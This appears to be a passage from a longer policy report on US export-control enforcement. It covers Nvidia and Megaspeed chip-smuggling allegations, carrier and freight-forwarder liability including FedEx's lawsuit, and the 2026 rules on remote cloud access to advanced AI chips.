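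Jensen Huang and Teter testified to Congress at the beginning of December. Huang could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what due diligence it had done or why it had stopped, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). He said that Teter was responsible for export compliance. The next day Teter said that "it really wasn't him", according to Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, quoted in *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026). Democrats and Republicans agreed on this point, although the committee's summaries are selective and its leaders had already criticised Nvidia strongly. Nvidia said that Teter had answered questions about its compliance programme and described steps to strengthen it, according to Paoletto's *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely'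 contradicted Jensen Huang* (2026).

At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Jensen Huang acknowledged that people had smuggled computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said that Nvidia had complied with the law and had found no proof that Megaspeed was involved (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). The Justice Department is still investigating Megaspeed and has subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, according to *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026).

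### A refusal and a failure by the same company

If Nvidia's account is right, it refused Megaspeed as a customer in June 2025 though no listing or letter required it to. That would usually count as overcompliance, but there were red flags: investigators had just asked about Megaspeed, and at some point the company kept Nvidia's staff away from some of the boxes. The refusal may therefore have been closer to a legal duty than the word "voluntary" suggests.

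The block also seems to have been ineffective. Teter testified that Nvidia blocked other companies in Alice Huang's network in November, but may not have told the server builders that supply customers in Southeast Asia. Builders that did not know about the block could still have sold to those companies.

The earlier failure lasted about two years. From 2023, billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware went to Megaspeed, a new company with Chinese origins, and the chief executive cannot say what checks Nvidia made. This was a failure of due diligence even if every chip turns out to be where Megaspeed said it was. Whether it was also illegal depends on who owned Megaspeed, where the chips went and what Nvidia's staff knew. Investigators have not publicly established any of these facts.

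The government was also slow. BIS suspected Megaspeed in 2024 but took about two years to list it, and Nvidia says it never received a letter about the company. Investigators may have wanted to avoid alerting a suspect. But if they expected Nvidia to stop suspect sales, they left it to guess what they knew. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, has asked the Commerce Department for a list of all "is informed" letters it has issued since January 2025, which should show whether it warned other suppliers.

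### Checks at other chip companies

Investigators had found similar weaknesses in the trade in cheaper chips. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, examined 27 Russian weapons and military systems and found at least 450 different foreign components, most of them from American companies. In 2024, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations asked four of these companies, AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments, how they tried to keep their products out of Russian weapons.

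The subcommittee's majority staff concluded that the companies had done too little to trace and stop diversion. The companies did not regularly audit their distributors' export compliance and were slow to follow up when researchers identified their parts in Russian weapons. A second staff report found that BIS had too few people and relied heavily on companies to police themselves. BIS had only about a dozen export control officers abroad.

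Many of the parts were ordinary chips that cost a few dollars and have thousands of civilian uses. Some had probably left the manufacturer years before the invasion, so finding a part in a missile does not prove that its maker broke the law. Tracing a chip would often cost more than the chip is worth, but that excuse is much weaker for an AI server that sells for hundreds of thousands of dollars.

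In two recent settlements, the companies knew who their customer was. In one, Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million. Its Chinese subsidiary had supplied the National University of Defense Technology, a military university on the Entity List, under the name of an affiliated design centre. A sales manager had warned colleagues to use the university's name only in Chinese characters. Screening for the English name would have found no match, because staff had kept that name out of the records.

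Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay a fine of about $252 million. It had sent equipment worth about $126 million through its South Korean subsidiary to SMIC, a Chinese chip manufacturer on the Entity List. The fine was twice the value of the sales, the most the law allows.

Even the maximum fine may not deter a profitable sale. Suppose that a sale is worth V and earns the seller a margin of mV. If the seller has a chance p of paying a fine of 2V, the expected fine exceeds the margin only when

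p × 2V > mV, or p > m/2.

Applied Materials has a gross margin of about 48%, so the chance of a fine would have to be above 24% to deter an illegal sale. For a chip maker with a 75% margin, it would have to be above 37.5%. A company also risks criminal charges, a damaged reputation and the loss of its right to export, so the deterrent is stronger than the fine alone.

### How many chips reach China

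The most widely cited estimate of AI chip smuggling comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because the estimate relies on press reports and other scattered evidence, and on assumptions about how much smuggling goes unreported.

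The *Financial Times* used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025. At the reported price of about $490,000 for a server with eight chips, that is about 16,000 chips, or a rate of about 65,000 a year. The $1 billion estimate is a minimum because it covers only sales for which the journalists found evidence.

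Claims about Megaspeed show how uncertain such figures are. Tom's Hardware says Alice Huang reportedly helped secure over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI GPU imports, and it relays an allegation that 240,000 restricted chips reached China with her help. EconoTimes says the company acquired far fewer processors, 136,000. The two reports give different totals for Megaspeed's purchases, and neither investigators nor a court has confirmed that any of the chips went to China.

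Prosecutions provide firmer evidence, but only of the cases that officials discover. The Justice Department says it has charged 17 people in six investigations over semiconductors worth billions of dollars. If those charges hold up, the lowest estimates of smuggling are probably too low. The charges are little help in judging the highest estimates, because nobody knows what share of smuggling leads to charges.

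### "Our customers' customers' customer"

Jensen Huang told the Senate that the smuggling happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". This is partly true. Nvidia has no contract with most of the companies that end up with its chips, and a reseller may refuse to name its customers for fear that the supplier will poach them. A dishonest buyer can also provide a convincing site address and end-use statement. If a chip maker had to guarantee every later resale, it might stop selling to small buyers, which would hurt the honest ones most.

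The defence works less well for Megaspeed, which was an official Nvidia partner. Nvidia executives met Alice Huang and one of the company's lawyers in 2025 to discuss Singapore's investigation. Journalists using trade and company records found purchases and ownership links that Nvidia either missed or did not pursue. Nvidia could also have required its server builders to report every sale to Megaspeed, with serial numbers. Its count was off by 50,000 chips, which suggests that it did not have a reliable record of those sales.

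Asking would not have been very expensive either. Suppose that a cloud company has 10,000 servers and has secretly sent 5% of them to China. An inspector picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see those machines. The chance that all 60 are there is about

0.95^60 ≈ 0.05,

so the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. This works only if the inspector chooses the machines. If Megaspeed could decide which boxes Nvidia opened, even a much larger inspection would have shown little.

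A seller's response to a missing machine matters as much as the inspection. Teter indicated that in 2025 he might not have considered a failure to confirm the location of up to 50 Blackwell chips a sign of smuggling. Fifty GB300s, which are Blackwell chips, cost about $2.2 million at the price Megaspeed paid. A delayed delivery or an inventory mistake can explain such a failure innocently, but the export guidance would require a seller to find the explanation before shipping more.

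Inspectors can also be deceived. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people connected to Super Micro over servers worth about $2.5 billion. They alleged that the defendants had shown inspectors non-working replicas in place of servers that had gone to China. Prosecutors did not charge the company.

On the public evidence, the reply that Nvidia did not ask is more convincing than the company's defence, at least for its largest customers. In his prepared statement, Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it *believed* was diverting them to China. The legal definition of knowledge is broader than belief, and a seller cannot escape it by deliberately avoiding the facts. But officials would have to prove that Nvidia's staff avoided the facts on purpose, which might be hard to distinguish from disorganisation.

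### Checking where a chip is

A location check would let a chip maker follow its products without relying on every company in the chain. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The time this takes limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so for a round trip of t milliseconds the greatest possible distance is

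d = 200 × t / 2 = 100t km.

If one of Firm A's chips replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 km of the server. A reply from Guangzhou, about 2,500 km away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. The owner can make the chip look further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look closer without extracting its secret key or breaking the software.

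Nvidia developed optional software for checking a chip's location in 2025. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill, would require some form of location check for advanced chips. A buyer who plans to resell the chips in China can turn down a check that is optional.

A slow or missing reply would not prove that someone had moved a chip. Jensen Huang testified that servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before installation, and a chip without power cannot reply. Suppose a million chips are abroad, smugglers have taken 10,000 of them and keep them all silent, and 2% of the rest are silent for innocent reasons. About 30,000 chips would then be silent, a third of them smuggled. That is a far higher share of real cases than one match in 530 name alerts, but someone would still have to visit the sites, and the seller would have to stop supplying customers that could not account for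 their chips.

The checks would mainly limit what sellers can claim not to know. Once a chip maker receives a list of chips that didn't respond to the checks, along with the server builder that bought each one, it has a red flag in its own records. It might then refuse small customers with unreliable internet connections, so the checks could also cause some overcompliance.

Location checks have other drawbacks. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over fears that its chips contained tracking or remote shutdown functions, which Nvidia denied. Foreign customers may prefer a supplier whose chips do not send their location to an American company, and a flaw in the checking system could give attackers a way in. Software updates could add the checks to some existing chips, but probably not to all of them. Even when a check correctly places a chip in Malaysia, a listed developer in China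 may be renting it over the internet.

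## Carriers and freight forwarders

An express carrier such as FedEx collects and delivers parcels, largely with its own aircraft and vans. A freight forwarder books space on other companies' ships, planes and trucks, and often files the export papers. Both can stop a shipment that the seller and the bank have let through, but they usually know less about the goods than the seller does.

### What a carrier can see

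A carrier has the sender's and recipient's names and addresses, the package's weight, and a declared description and value of its contents. It rarely knows what the recipient will do with the goods. According to FedEx's *Complaint for Declaratory, Injunctive, and Other Relief* (2019), which began its lawsuit against the Commerce Department, most customers hand over packages they have already sealed. Todd, Gomez and MacCallum, lawyers who write about logistics, point out that such companies do not own the goods or choose the customers, and often never touch the cargo.

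A carrier that opens a parcel might still not know whether export rules apply to what is inside. FedEx gives the example of a computer sent from Germany to Indonesia. American export rules can apply if controlled American parts make up more than a certain share of the computer's value, which nobody can tell by looking at it.

Whether American export rules apply to a parcel also depends on its route. Many parcels between two foreign countries pass through FedEx's hub in Memphis, and the rules apply to them while they are there. A Japanese camera with no American parts could therefore go legally to a listed Chinese company on a direct flight, but would need a licence if it went through Memphis.

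### Screening millions of parcels

FedEx carries about 15 million packages a day and checks the sender and recipient of each, which makes 30 million checks. If its software wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, staff would have 30,000 false alerts to review every day. At five minutes each, the reviews would take 2,500 hours, or more than 300 people working eight-hour days. A bank can often hold a payment while it investigates, but an express carrier may have promised delivery by the next morning.

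Carriers can reduce the alerts by flagging only exact matches. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) alleged in 2017 that FedEx's software flagged a recipient only if the name exactly matched the full name on the Entity List, even when the address was identical or nearly identical. FedEx had carried aircraft parts and equipment to a French company that BIS had linked to Iran's military, and to a Pakistani nuclear research institute. Both recipients had been on the list for years.

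Addresses are especially useful when a listed company changes its name. The company can register a new name within days, but someone still has to be at the delivery address to receive the parcel, so an address check can find the company if it keeps its old warehouse. The red flags in BIS's *Freight forwarder guidance and best practices* include an address similar to a listed party's and a business address that turns out to be someone's home. In June 2024, BIS put eight addresses in Hong Kong on the Entity List without naming the companies there.

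An address check can flag innocent companies that share an office building with a listed one. It fails if the buyer uses a forwarder's address, because the carrier then sees only the forwarder.

### FedEx against the Commerce Department

BIS had been fining carriers for years before the lawsuit. FreightWaves' *FedEx, DHL, Exel settle U.S. export violations* reports early penalties of $40,000 for FedEx and $18,000 for DHL. In 2011, FedEx paid $370,000 over six alleged violations involving Syria, the United Arab Emirates and China. Five of these were only attempted exports, according to Export Law Blog.

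The 2017 charges covered 53 alleged violations. FedEx settled them in 2018 for $500,000 and agreed to outside audits of its export compliance. The penalty was almost nine times the value of the goods, which were worth $58,091, but far below the legal maximum. At the $300,000 per violation that FedEx cites, 53 violations could have led to a penalty of $15.9 million.

FedEx sued the Commerce Department in June 2019. It argued that the rules made it police the contents of packages it could not realistically inspect, and that the law usually protects carriers from such liability. American drug law, for instance, makes an exception for carriers. Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary, replied on television that carriers "cannot knowingly ship" prohibited items, Android Authority reported, but his department was holding FedEx liable whether or not it knew it was shipping them.

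A district court dismissed the case in 2020. The judge thought it reasonable to hold carriers to a high standard because they were "repeat players" with the knowledge and scale to follow the rules, according to the law firm Steptoe. On appeal, FedEx argued only that the department had exceeded its legal powers.

The appeals court ruled against FedEx in July 2022. Judge Millett (2022), in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*, gave three main reasons. The export control statute requires wilfulness for a crime and knowledge for some other violations, but specifies no state of mind for civil aiding and abetting. In 1993, the same court had already accepted strict liability for "causing" a violation. Courts also give the government extra latitude on national security.

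The court decided only that the statute does not clearly forbid strict liability, not that strict liability is the best reading of it. Congress has excluded export controls from the ordinary procedure for challenging agency decisions, so FedEx had to show that the department had plainly broken the law. Such a claim is a long shot, and the court compared it to a "Hail Mary pass" in American football.

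In 2024 the same court interpreted a similar phrase differently and set aside a $1 million fine against Amazon. The Department of Agriculture had fined the company for helping foreign sellers import prohibited plant and animal products through its warehouses. The department argued that Amazon's intent did not matter, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The D.C. Circuit (2024) ruled that civil liability for aiding and abetting generally requires conscious participation. The case concerned other statutes, so it does not free carriers from strict liability under export law.

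### Do carriers refuse lawful parcels?

Carriers have good reason to improve their screening because, under strict liability, ignorance is no defence. Better screening can also reduce the penalty, because BIS considers how culpable the carrier was and may close a minor, isolated case with a warning letter. But refusing a doubtful parcel often costs the carrier less than improving its screening.

The 2018 settlement works out at about $9,400 per violation. Suppose a parcel earns the carrier $10 and checking it costs nothing. The carrier should accept it only if

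p × $9,400 < $10, or p < 0.11%,

where p is the chance that the parcel leads to a penalty. It would therefore refuse any group of parcels in which more than about one in 940 brought such a penalty. The chip distributor in the earlier example would accept a 16% chance of a much larger one, because its margin was $50 million. The same system can therefore make a carrier too cautious and a chip seller too careless.

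Verdier infers from the FedEx ruling that "thousands of innocent packages may go undelivered", but offers no data. The most direct evidence is FedEx's complaint, in which it says it can comply only by refusing every package to a party on the Entity List, including lawful ones. This is plausible, because screening software can recognise a listed name but not the contents of a sealed box. However, FedEx had an interest in making the burden look heavy, and it did not count the lawful parcels it had refused. It also claims that the rules require it to refuse "a large share" of its international shipments, which is hard to believe because listed parties receive only a tiny fraction of the world's parcels.

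Some of the refusals may also be less excessive than they look. If FedEx would have routed a camera through Memphis, it was right to refuse to carry it without a licence, though another carrier could have delivered it legally by a different route.

Comparing refusals before and after July 2022 would reveal little, because BIS had removed the word "knowingly" from its regulation in the 1980s and had long applied strict liability. A better test would track parcels sent to newly listed companies and compare American carriers with foreign carriers that avoid the United States. Carriers have the records for this but have not published them. There is reasonable evidence that carriers issue blanket refusals to listed parties, but hardly any on how often they turn away customers who are not listed.

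### Huawei's missing parcels

FedEx misrouted parcels sent to Huawei soon after BIS listed the Chinese company in May 2019. Fortune (2019) reported that FedEx had sent four packages meant for Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen to a depot in the United States. Huawei said that two packages for its offices in China had come from Japan, according to BusinessLIVE's *FedEx apologises to Huawei as packages ‘misrouted in error’* (2019). FedEx apologised and said that nobody outside FedEx had requested the misrouting.

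In June, FedEx refused to deliver a Huawei phone sent from Britain to the United States. It called this refusal a mistake too. The refusal went beyond the Entity List, which restricts supplies to Huawei, not deliveries of its phones to other people.

China opened an investigation into FedEx on 14 June. In July, Chinese state media reported that investigators suspected the company of holding up more than 100 Huawei packages (DW, *China probes FedEx over Huawei deliveries*, 2019). *China Disputes FedEx's Explanation for 'Misdirected' Huawei Parcels* (Zhao, 2019) reports that the investigators also rejected FedEx's explanation that it had simply misdirected the parcels.

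FedEx then gave a different explanation, saying it had handled the shipments while trying to comply with an "unclear" BIS order. Both accounts could be true if staff or software misapplied a new instruction. But a parcel from Japan to China does not necessarily fall under American export rules, and sending it to the United States brings it under them, so the diversion makes little sense even as a precaution.

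Nobody has published what was in the 100 packages or why each one was stopped, and the figure comes from a government that was in a trade dispute with Washington. The incidents show that a carrier can misapply a listing within days, but not how often this happens. FedEx lost Huawei's business over them, at a time when China was preparing its own list of "unreliable" foreign companies.

### What forwarders have to do

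BIS (2024) updated its advice to forwarders in March 2024. When an American exporter hires a forwarder to file its export declaration, the forwarder must obtain any missing licence details and resolve differences between the invoice and the exporter's instructions. It must also make sure the shipment matches its licence, and correct the declaration if the details change. BIS describes screening every known party as a best practice rather than a duty, but strict liability makes skipping it risky.

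The forwarder can have a larger role if the foreign buyer arranges the transport. Suppose Firm A, the Malaysian data-centre company, hires an American forwarder to collect its 1,000 servers and accepts responsibility for the licence in writing. The forwarder, as Firm A's agent, then becomes the exporter under the regulations, although it knows less about the servers than the seller does. BIS warns forwarders to be suspicious if a third-country company with no clear connection to the deal pays for such a shipment.

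Parcel forwarders create another gap because they give foreign shoppers an American delivery address and then send the purchases abroad, so the shop may see only a domestic sale. One forwarder, USGoBuy of Oregon, settled export charges in 2021 but broke the rules again, and in June 2024 BIS took away its export privileges for three years. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, this was apparently the first order of its kind in more than five years.

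Some forwarders help buyers evade the rules. DLA Piper's *Eleview settlement highlights US enforcement of export control rules on Russia* (2025) describes a Virginia forwarder that sent more than $6 million of American goods towards Russia between February 2022 and June 2023. It used three routes:

| Declared destination | Shipments | Approximate value | What Eleview concealed |
|---|---:|---:|---|
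| Turkey | 23 | $1.3 million | The equipment was for a Russian telecoms company |
| Finland | 82 | $3.4 million | Russian postal labels were under the pallet wrapping |
| Kazakhstan | 52 | $1.5 million | The goods were for users in Russia |

BIS agents had visited Eleview in March 2022 to explain the new restrictions on Russia. The company pleaded guilty in October 2025 and paid a fine of $125,000, reduced from $600,000 because it could not afford more. The reduced fine was about 2% of the value of the goods, whereas FedEx paid almost nine times the value of its shipments for violations it said it could not have prevented. Prison is a stronger threat than fines to a small forwarder with little money. In February 2026, Eleview's owner was sentenced to three years in prison and a senior employee to one year, according to CDLLife's *Virginia freight forwarder sentenced for illegally shipping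 millions worth of U.S. goods* (2026).

BIS also rewards forwarders that inform on others. One forwarder had helped send servers and network switches to Iran. It avoided a fine by assisting the investigation, which led to two seizures, and then helping with a case against another party.

BIS counted about $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024, although large exporters such as Cadence accounted for much of the total. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) notes that the government has also slowed its training and outreach. This slowdown probably hurts small forwarders most, because they are less likely to have their own export lawyers.

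The November 2026 rule on advanced chips makes one check easier. A forwarder cannot easily find out who will rent Firm A's servers, but it can see that the servers are going to Malaysia and ask for the licence or proof of an exception. This still depends on an honest declaration, because the forwarder may not ask for either if the crate is labelled as ordinary computer equipment.

### Routes and changes of destination

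A seller often knows only where it asked the carrier to deliver the goods, while the carrier knows where they went, who signed for them, and whether someone changed the destination on the way. If Firm A asked the forwarder to send its servers from Kuala Lumpur to Hong Kong, the forwarder would know before the seller did and could hold the crates while it checked whether the licence covered Hong Kong.

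In December 2023, US agencies warned that evaders often use unusual routes and ship goods through third countries, according to the law firm DLA Piper. The firm suggests that shipping companies check that labels, tracking data and recipient lists match one another and the declared destination. An honest carrier that handled the pallets for Finland might have found the Russian labels. But indirect routes through hubs such as Singapore and Dubai are also normal in freight. A carrier that refused everything travelling through a hub would lose far more lawful trade than one that investigated changes made after the goods left.

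Weight is another clue. A server with eight advanced chips weighs roughly 130 kg, so Firm A's order would weigh about 130 tonnes before packaging. A shipment of similar weight leaving the same warehouse a month later would be worth questioning, even if the paperwork described it as furniture. But if Firm A hired a different carrier for the second journey, neither carrier would see both shipments. The seller could ask the first carrier for proof of delivery, but someone would have to combine both carriers' records to notice that the servers had left.

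## Cloud providers

A cloud provider rents out computers that stay in its own data centre, and customers use them over the internet. A blacklisted AI developer can therefore rent servers in Malaysia without needing a distributor or freight forwarder. Until November 2026, American export controls seldom applied to such rentals.

### Why renting was not exporting

The export regulations cover goods, software and technology. In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that they do not cover computing capacity supplied over a network, since the customer receives none of these. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014. Similarly, BIS held that foreigners could use software on American servers remotely as long as they could not download it.

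Buying the same chips was much harder. Since November 2023, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a subsidiary of a Chinese company, even if the subsidiary is in another country. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the rule still applied, according to Crowell's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). So Firm A, the Malaysian data-centre company, needed a licence to sell even one of its servers to a Chinese developer's local subsidiary, although it could rent all 1,000 servers to that subsidiary without a licence.

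Unlike the Entity List, sanctions cover services as well as goods. An American provider may not give someone on the SDN List even an email account, but it could legally rent a supercomputer to a company on the Entity List. BIS narrowed this freedom slightly in May 2025. It warned that chip suppliers might need a licence to supply a cloud provider if they knew the chips would be used to train models for a Chinese company's work on weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, though suppliers would rarely know this.

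### Proposals for identity checks

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making cloud providers identify their customers, much as banks do. It covered American companies that rent out basic computing and storage, and their foreign resellers. They would have had to record each foreign customer's name, address, contact details, means of payment and internet addresses, and verify the customer's identity. They would also have had to identify anyone who substantially controlled the customer or owned at least 25% of it, and tell the government about foreigners training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

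The proposal's legal basis was an emergency order against hackers, and its main purpose was to help investigators trace an account to a person. It would have let the department restrict particular customers or countries, but it would not have barred Chinese companies in general. It would not have applied to Firm A unless Firm A resold an American company's cloud. The department had not adopted the proposal by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order that the AI reporting duty was based on.

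Checking every foreign customer is expensive when many of them spend only a few dollars a month. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had suggested a narrower scheme in 2023, under which providers would check only customers who rent enough computing to train a frontier model. Such customers pay enough to cover a thorough enquiry. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips cost

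760 × $2 × 8,760 hours ≈ $13.3 million a year.

Even a $50,000 investigation would cost less than 0.4% of that. A bank has a reason to refuse a customer if vetting a $4,000 account costs $6,000. A cloud provider with a tenant this large has no such reason, and may instead be tempted to avoid vetting the tenant thoroughly.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items in the same way as exports, with licences and penalties. Wise (2026) warns that it could disrupt cloud companies' compliance systems, which have been based for nearly 20 years on the assumption that renting is not exporting. A bipartisan group introduced a Senate version, but the Senate had not passed it when BIS acted. Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, followed in June 2026.

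Since January 2026, BIS has required Chinese chip buyers to screen their customers, including those who use the chips remotely. Under the rule, published in the Federal Register, a Chinese cloud company that buys H200 chips would have to turn away Chinese companies on the Entity List.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

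The rule still controls chips, not computing services. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies from China or another restricted country, such as Russia, Iran or Cuba. This includes computing that those companies access through an intermediary. BIS will review licence applications case by case.

The distributor that sells servers to Firm A is responsible for what it knows at the time of the sale. As elsewhere in the export regulations, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable. If Firm A takes on a large Chinese tenant a year later, Firm A becomes responsible for the licence, even though the servers have not moved. According to Morrison Foerster, the same applies to a later owner of the chips that had no part in the original sale. Companies also cannot rely on the usual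 exception for foreign products with only a small share of American parts, so the control still applies to a chip built into a foreign-made server.

Whether a cloud provider needs a licence depends on where the tenant or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but the provider's due diligence must cover any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the restricted countries. If a Chinese investor owns 5% of a German tenant, that stake does not create a licence requirement, but the provider is still supposed to find out about it. Overseas data centres that serve companies from restricted countries must also identify the end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

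The threshold of 12 million units of total processing performance applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and balance work between them. Suppose Firm A rents a Chinese company 60 servers in Kuala Lumpur and 60 in Johor, each with eight H100s. Each site supplies

60 × 8 × 15,800 ≈ 7.6 million units,

which is below the threshold, but together they supply 15.2 million. Firm A needs a licence if the sites are linked and may not need one if they are separate. Newer chips reach the threshold in much smaller numbers. Nvidia's GB200 scores about 40,000, so 300 of them are enough, or just over four standard racks.

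Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", which could be worse than a fine for a company that needs new chips every year or two. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. Many providers had relied on the 2009 opinion.

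The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which videos or products to show app users. A provider may find it hard to tell whether a customer qualifies, since the customer can switch the same chips from ranking videos to training a language model within a day.

American cloud companies can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence in return for monthly reports, but this exception covers only the chips' destination. An American company with a data centre in Malaysia still needs permission before it rents a large cluster to a Chinese tenant.

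There are at least two ways around the rule. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not seem to cover chips that never leave the United States. The 2024 proposal would have covered American data centres but not most foreign ones. A Chinese company could also rent 90 H100 servers from each of ten unrelated providers. It would then have 7,200 chips, although each provider supplied only 11.4 million units. Scattered chips are poorly suited to training one large model, which needs fast connections between chips, but they work well for answering users' questions.

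A single site below the threshold can also do a lot. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of V3, its main model of December 2024. The chips were H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. A cluster of 750 would need

2,800,000 / 750 ≈ 3,730 hours,

or about five months. That is too slow for a developer at the frontier but would suit many others.

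### What a provider can see

The licence test depends on how much computing a tenant rents and who the tenant is. Firm A knows the amount from its billing, but the tenant's identity is harder to establish.

A customer opening a cloud account gives a name, an email address and usually a company registration. Screening these details will find a blacklisted company that uses its own name, but not a new subsidiary with a different name. Small customers can often sign up online within minutes, but a large cluster, such as 95 servers, requires negotiation and usually a long contract. The provider's staff will therefore have spoken to someone at the company and can ask about its business.

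Firm A can also check where a customer's payments come from. If a Singaporean start-up's invoices are paid from a bank account in Shanghai, that is a red flag. But a Chinese parent can put capital into the start-up, which then pays from its own account in Singapore. Firm A would see an ordinary local transfer, and only the start-up's bank would know where the money had come from.

A company's headquarters can be hard to establish because company registers record where it is incorporated, which may not be where its managers work. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands and has its headquarters in Beijing. Manus, a developer of AI agents with Chinese founders, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Some such moves are real and others exist mostly on paper, so Firm A would have to judge from facts such as where the directors live and where the engineers work.

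The internet address a tenant connects from suggests where its staff are, but anyone can hide it for a few dollars a month with a virtual private network, which routes the connection through another country. Location also does not determine whether the rule applies. A Chinese company is a restricted customer even when its engineers work in Singapore, while a German company with engineers in Shanghai is not. A provider that blocked every Chinese address would therefore turn away some permitted users and miss some restricted ones.

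A cloud provider can get an idea of what kind of work a tenant is doing from power use and network traffic, without reading any of the tenant's data. Training a large model typically keeps hundreds of connected chips near full power for weeks, whereas a chatbot's load rises and falls with its users' daily routines. The provider cannot tell from these patterns who owns the model, and a weather simulation may look much the same as a training run. The patterns are most useful when they conflict with what the tenant has said, for example when a company that claims to run an online shop keeps 750 chips at full power all night.

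Resellers hide most of these signals. Suppose Firm A rents 150 servers to a reseller, which passes 100 of them to a Chinese developer and the rest to local universities. The developer's share is about 12.6 million units, above the threshold, but Firm A sees only one account, paid for by a company in Kuala Lumpur. The rule covers indirect access, so Firm A has good reason to ask for the reseller's customer list, but the reseller may refuse for fear of losing those customers.

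Privacy also limits enforcement by cloud providers. They promise not to inspect what customers store or run, and banks and hospitals would not use them otherwise. Some chips can encrypt a customer's work so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. Providers can check who is renting a big cluster without seeing any of this data, so privacy is a weak objection to those identity checks. It is a much stronger objection to searching customers' data for signs of a forbidden model, or to keeping identity records on millions of small customers.

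### Customers who lost service

Cloud providers can withdraw their services unusually easily. A company that loses its cloud account may lose its email, documents and software within minutes, whereas a bank that closes an account eventually returns the money.

The EU put Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, on its sanctions list on 18 July 2025 because of its links to Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, which owns 49.13% of it. Four days later, Microsoft cut off Nayara's access to its email, Teams messaging and its own data. Nayara said that it had paid for the licences in full and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. It moved its email to an Indian provider and went to the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the service on 30 July and said that it was in talks with the EU about continuing it.

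Nayara was probably right about American law. The United States did not put Rosneft on the SDN List until October 2025, and even then Rosneft's stake alone would have been too small to trigger OFAC's 50 percent rule. EU sanctions bind companies formed in the EU and business done there, but not an American company or its Indian subsidiary acting elsewhere. They may still have applied if one of Microsoft's European subsidiaries or data centres helped supply the service, but Microsoft has not made clear whether one did. If so, the suspension may have been lawful and restoring the service the riskier decision; otherwise, Microsoft overcomplied by following rules that did not bind it.

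In February 2025 the United States put Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, on the SDN List over the court's investigations of Americans and Israelis. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and switched to Proton, a Swiss service. The court itself was not on the list, and Microsoft said that it had been in contact with the court throughout and had never suspended services to the court as a whole.

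The order behind the sanctions forbids Americans to provide services to or for the benefit of a listed person. On a plain reading, that includes an email account, so it is not clear that Microsoft did more than the law required. But when the United States listed four of the court's judges that June, Microsoft left their accounts open and told the *New York Times* that it had changed its policy. One possible justification is that Microsoft's customer is the court, not the individual judge. That reasoning, if correct, would also have allowed Khan to keep his account.

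Other American companies later cut off court officials. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge whom the United States sanctioned in August 2025, told *Le Monde* that companies including Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts, and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. The order left American companies little choice, and the harm came mainly from the breadth of the sanctions. The court decided later that year to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source alternative.

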